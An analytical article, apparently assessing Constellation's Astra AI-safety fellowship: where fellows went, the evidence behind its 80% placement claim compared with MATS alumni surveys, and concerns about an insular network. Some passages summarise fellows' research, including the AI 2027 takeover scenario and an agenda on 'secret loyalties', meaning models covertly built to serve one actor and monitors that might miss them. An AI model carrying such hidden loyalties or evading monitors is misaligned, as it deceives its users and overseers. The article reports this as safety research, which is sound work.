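| Experienced professional from another industry, still exploring the field | Short visit to Constellation | Varies | Time at the research centre |

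## Where fellows went and what the record shows

Constellation does not appear to have published a list of its first Astra cohort, but testimonials, staff pages and a research paper identify seven of its members. These seven are not a random sample, since Constellation chose which testimonials to publish.

Michael Chen worked with METR during the fellowship and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. In a testimonial on Constellation's Astra page, Chen says the programme "directly led to my current role". Aryan Bhatt's move to Redwood seems to have taken longer, since Bhatt says that working with Buck Shlegeris "eventually" led to the job. Both joined the organisation they had worked with as fellows, as would be expected from a long job trial.

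For the others, the link between Astra and the job is less direct. Martin Soto, now at the UK AI Security Institute, says conversations at Constellation were a source of learning and opportunities, but doesn't say that any of them led to the job. Felix Binder moved from cognitive science into AI safety and is now a research scientist at Meta. In a testimonial for Constellation, Binder doubts that this would have happened without its community and Astra, but doesn't mention whether the Meta job is in safety. Henry Sleight, a fellow under Ethan Perez of Anthropic, also built up MATS's London programme before joining Constellation's staff.

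### How *AI 2027* began

The other two known fellows, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, worked with Daniel Kokotajlo on what became *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become far better than people at every intellectual task within about a year. In one of its two endings, developers keep racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down for a few months and build systems that share human aims.

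Lifland described the writing of *AI 2027* on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). He wrote most of the first version in early 2024, during Astra, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of that year, after the fellowship ended. Dean worked on the project part-time, mainly on forecasts of computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team published more than a year after Lifland started. It is fair to credit Astra with the collaboration and the first draft, but most of the work came later.

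Lifland and Dean say in their testimonial that they co-founded the AI Futures Project with Kokotajlo after Astra, but Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, credits Kokotajlo with founding it and lists Lifland and Dean among the team. Either way, the two fellows started working with Kokotajlo through Astra. Before Astra, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland had worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant, and co-created TextAttack, a tool for finding inputs that fool language models.

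*Romeo Dean*, a profile published by the think tank IAPS, describes Dean's six months as an Astra fellow. That is about twice the advertised length, so at least one fellow apparently stayed on before Constellation offered a formal extension. Dean then became a visiting fellow at Constellation and a fellow at IAPS while finishing a master's degree at Harvard.

### Research by Astra fellows

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), the best-documented research from the first cohort, tests whether language models have information about themselves that an outside observer can't work out. Its acknowledgements state that Binder did the work "as part of an Astra Fellowship at Constellation". Owain Evans, one of Astra's advisors, had the original idea and supervised the project. Binder wrote the research proposal and built the first version of most of the experiments.

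The team trained a model to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its reply to a given prompt would be. They then trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new tasks. If the first model had learned about itself only from the training examples, it should have had no consistent advantage over the second.

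Each model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's generally stronger GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Extra training data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. When the team changed GPT-4o's behaviour through further training, its answers about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

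The effect was limited to simple tasks. Models could not predict properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) later questioned how much this shows, pointing out that a model may predict itself better than another model predicts it simply because the two differ in training or design. Its experiments compared models' statements about grammar with the probabilities they gave to sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

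*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) accepts that Binder's experiment shows "privileged access", meaning that the model uses information an outsider lacks. But it argues that introspection in a stronger sense also requires a model to represent its own internal states as such. A model could pass Binder's test by working out what it would say and then picking out the second character, a mechanism Binder and colleagues had suggested themselves. When Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) published the paper at a machine-learning conference, they changed "evidence for introspection" in the abstract to "evidence for privileged access", a claim that is easier to defend. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, calls the evidence on privileged access "mixed".

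Joe Kwon's work on secretly loyal AI comes from the early 2026 cohort. In its call for strategy applicants, Constellation quotes Kwon, then a fellow, as saying that feedback at Astra helped with writing the agenda for this work. Kwon posted the agenda on 13 May 2026 with nine co-authors. Of the co-authors, Evans, Ryan Greenblatt and Dave Banerjee are current Astra mentors, and Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson were advisors in 2024.

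*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately made it serve a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors. The actor could be a government, a company or a single executive. Some loyalties would operate only in narrow circumstances, while others would leave the model to judge when and how to help. The agenda proposes building test models with such loyalties, checking whether existing defences catch them, studying which attacks are feasible, protecting the systems that monitor AI, and finding ways to remove a loyalty once it is discovered. One reader objected that the work could also help attackers. An author agreed, but replied that researchers can publish what they learn from test models without explaining how they built the models.

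Constellation also credits fellows with an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but its call for applicants lists no authors or results.

### The 80% claim

Constellation's main evidence that Astra leads to jobs is a single statement that over 80% of the first cohort "are now working full-time in AI safety roles". Constellation does not say who counted the fellows, when, or how many they counted.

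The figure is at least 14 months old. Opportunities for Youth listed it in September 2025, and Constellation was still using it in November 2026. With about 20 people, a single job change moves the rate by five percentage points, so it could easily have stayed above 80% throughout. The current version also names the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as an employer, which the 2025 listing did not, so someone may have rechecked the figure or may only have updated the list of employers.

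The wording varies too. In April 2026 bruce, writing about "our first cohort", said that 80% "landed full-time AIS roles after Astra". This is a different claim, because a fellow who took a safety job in 2024 and left it a year later would have landed a role but wouldn't be working in one now. Dean, who was still a student for a time after Astra but now works at the AI Futures Project, could be an example of the reverse.

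Constellation planned for about 20 fellows. If exactly 20 took part, "over 80%" means at least 17. Only seven fellows are publicly identifiable, so outsiders can't check at least ten of the successes. Constellation names seven employers in its claim, and the known fellows account for three of them: Redwood, METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

The result also depends on whether Constellation reached everyone. If it heard from 15 of the 20 fellows and 13 of those had safety jobs, it could truthfully report a rate of 87% among respondents, but the rate for the whole cohort could be anywhere from 65% to 90%.

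If Constellation did reach everyone, 17 out of 20 is the exact figure for that cohort and needs no margin of error. But an applicant wants to know what a programme like this usually achieves, and 20 people are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for 17 out of 20 runs from about 64% to 95%. Applying that range to later cohorts assumes they resemble the first, but Astra is now longer, has a placement team and operates in a different job market.

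Even an exact placement rate doesn't measure Astra's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what its fellows did and what they would have done without it. Astra selects people who are already good at the work and want a career in it. If 12 of the 20 would have found safety jobs anyway, Astra added five, but if 16 would have, it added one. Chen's and Binder's testimonials help a little because they suggest that Astra mattered to them, but fellows can't observe what their careers would have been without it.

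Each job also has other applicants. If Redwood would otherwise have hired someone almost as good as Bhatt, Astra changed Bhatt's career much more than it changed the field. The field gains more if Redwood would have left the post empty, and some evidence suggests that employers do leave posts empty. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that extremely selective hiring was keeping promising people out. A five-month trial could persuade a cautious employer to hire someone it would otherwise have turned down.

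The obvious test is to compare fellows with applicants who reached the final stage and narrowly missed a place, but one cohort would be too small to settle much. If 17 of 20 fellows and 12 of 20 near-miss applicants had safety jobs, the 25-point gap would not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Constellation would need to pool several cohorts, and the second finished only this year.

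### How MATS counts its alumni

MATS has published much more about its alumni than Constellation has. In 2024, a MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes found that 78% of respondents were working on alignment. That is close to Astra's figure, but it includes the 29% of respondents who were doing independent research. Only 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control. The programmes ran between late 2021 and summer 2023, so their alumni also entered an earlier job market.

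| Group | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, first cohort (about 20 places) | Working full-time in an AI safety role | Over 80% |
| MATS, first four programmes (72 respondents) | Job or internship in alignment or control | 49% |
| The same 72 respondents | The above, or independent alignment research | 78% |
| MATS alumni, as described in its summer 2026 call | Working directly in AI safety or security | About 80% |

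Only 46% of alumni answered the 2024 survey, which implies about 157 alumni. If everyone who didn't reply were counted as a failure, the 78% would fall to about 36%. If they were all counted as successes, it would rise to about 90%. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but the range shows how much a response rate matters, and Constellation has not given one.

MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme. It said that about 80% of alumni worked in safety or security and around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups.

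A separate MATS analysis of a survey from the third quarter of 2025 treats its results as an upper bound, on the grounds that successful alumni were more likely to respond. The summary puts 50 to 80% or more of respondents at AI safety organisations, but the underlying table implies about 95%. The table also puts about 81% at leading AI companies, which is hard to believe and suggests a coding error or overlapping categories.

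Its question about how MATS helped is more useful. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Respondents could apparently choose more than one answer. Much of the benefit they reported came from becoming easier for employers to find and trust. Astra probably works in a similar way, because it relies heavily on mentors who can hire.

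MATS also asked alumni in 2024 whether the programme had harmed them. Most reported no harm. One described a slightly negative experience that left them feeling they had no place in the field, and another thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Constellation has published no comparable criticism from Astra fellows.

### The early 2026 cohort

Constellation has not published placement figures for its second cohort, whose extension ended in June 2026. It quotes three fellows, Harry Mayne, Yong Zheng-Xin and Andy Wang, who praise the mentoring and the community. Mayne worked with Evans, and Wang reports gaining the confidence to contribute to AI safety. None of the three mentions a job. Five months is not long for a job search, and some fellows may have gone back to a degree, so the lack of placement information means little so far. It will be more significant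 if Constellation is still relying on the 2024 cohort's placements when it next recruits.

### A small network

Published criticism of Astra itself seems scarce. The concerns below are based mostly on how the programme works, and Constellation may not have had a chance to respond to them.

One concern is that Astra favours insiders, since Constellation encourages applicants to both streams to name a referee from its network. A mentor choosing between two strangers will reasonably give more weight to a colleague's opinion than to an unknown professor's, because the colleague knows what the job requires. This disadvantages able people who have never been to Berkeley. yeedrag got in without such a referee, but one case can't show how much having one helps, which would require comparing admission rates for applicants with and without one.

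Coefficient Giving's influence is harder to avoid. Besides funding Constellation and supplying many of Astra's strategy mentors, it supported Evans and Chua during the introspection project, and two of its mentors gave feedback on Kwon's agenda. A fellow who thinks the funder's priorities are mistaken may hesitate to tell a mentor whose employer could pay for their next project. But grantmakers see proposals from across the field and know which problems nobody is working on, so Astra would lose valuable advice by excluding them. Adding more strategy mentors who don't depend on Coefficient Giving for money would be a better remedy, though they may be hard to find in this field.

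Some of the same people also appear in several roles. Sleight was an Astra fellow, built a programme at MATS and now works for Constellation, and Dean has been an Astra fellow, a visiting fellow and an Astra mentor. An applicant who chose MATS instead would still be close to the same group, since MATS's *AI Futures Project* lists Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, and Larsen and Lifland also mentor at Astra. If people who work and eat together share a mistaken view about AI, they are likely to pass it on to the fellows they train and then hire.

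Constellation sees this closeness as Astra's main advantage. It expects fellows to gain more from five months in its community than from doing the same work elsewhere, and Bhatt says it has "the highest density of AI safety talent" anywhere. Kwon's agenda supports this, since few junior researchers could assemble that list of co-authors from another city. Publishing the work also exposes it to people outside the circle, such as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel of New York University, who questioned what the introspection results show. This is a safeguard for research papers, but much strategy work consists of private advice and funding decisions that outsiders never see.

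Some Astra fellows go to the companies building the most powerful AI. Constellation lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among their employers, but does not say how many fellows each has hired or for which teams. Safety researchers at these companies can study the newest models and influence how the companies use them. But staff can change teams, and a safety fellowship can also help people get jobs making models more capable. Two MATS alumni said in the 2024 survey that they worked on pretraining at Anthropic, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, although one also worked on alignment.

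Defenders of these programmes can answer that safety is a much smaller field than capabilities. If ten people work on capabilities for every one on safety, a programme that sends nine graduates into safety and one into capabilities adds 90 times as much to safety as to capabilities, relative to each field's size. This argument assumes that proportional growth in safety offsets proportional growth in capabilities. People have little reason to accept it if they think that faster AI progress is itself the main danger, or that safety teams make risky companies look more responsible than they are.
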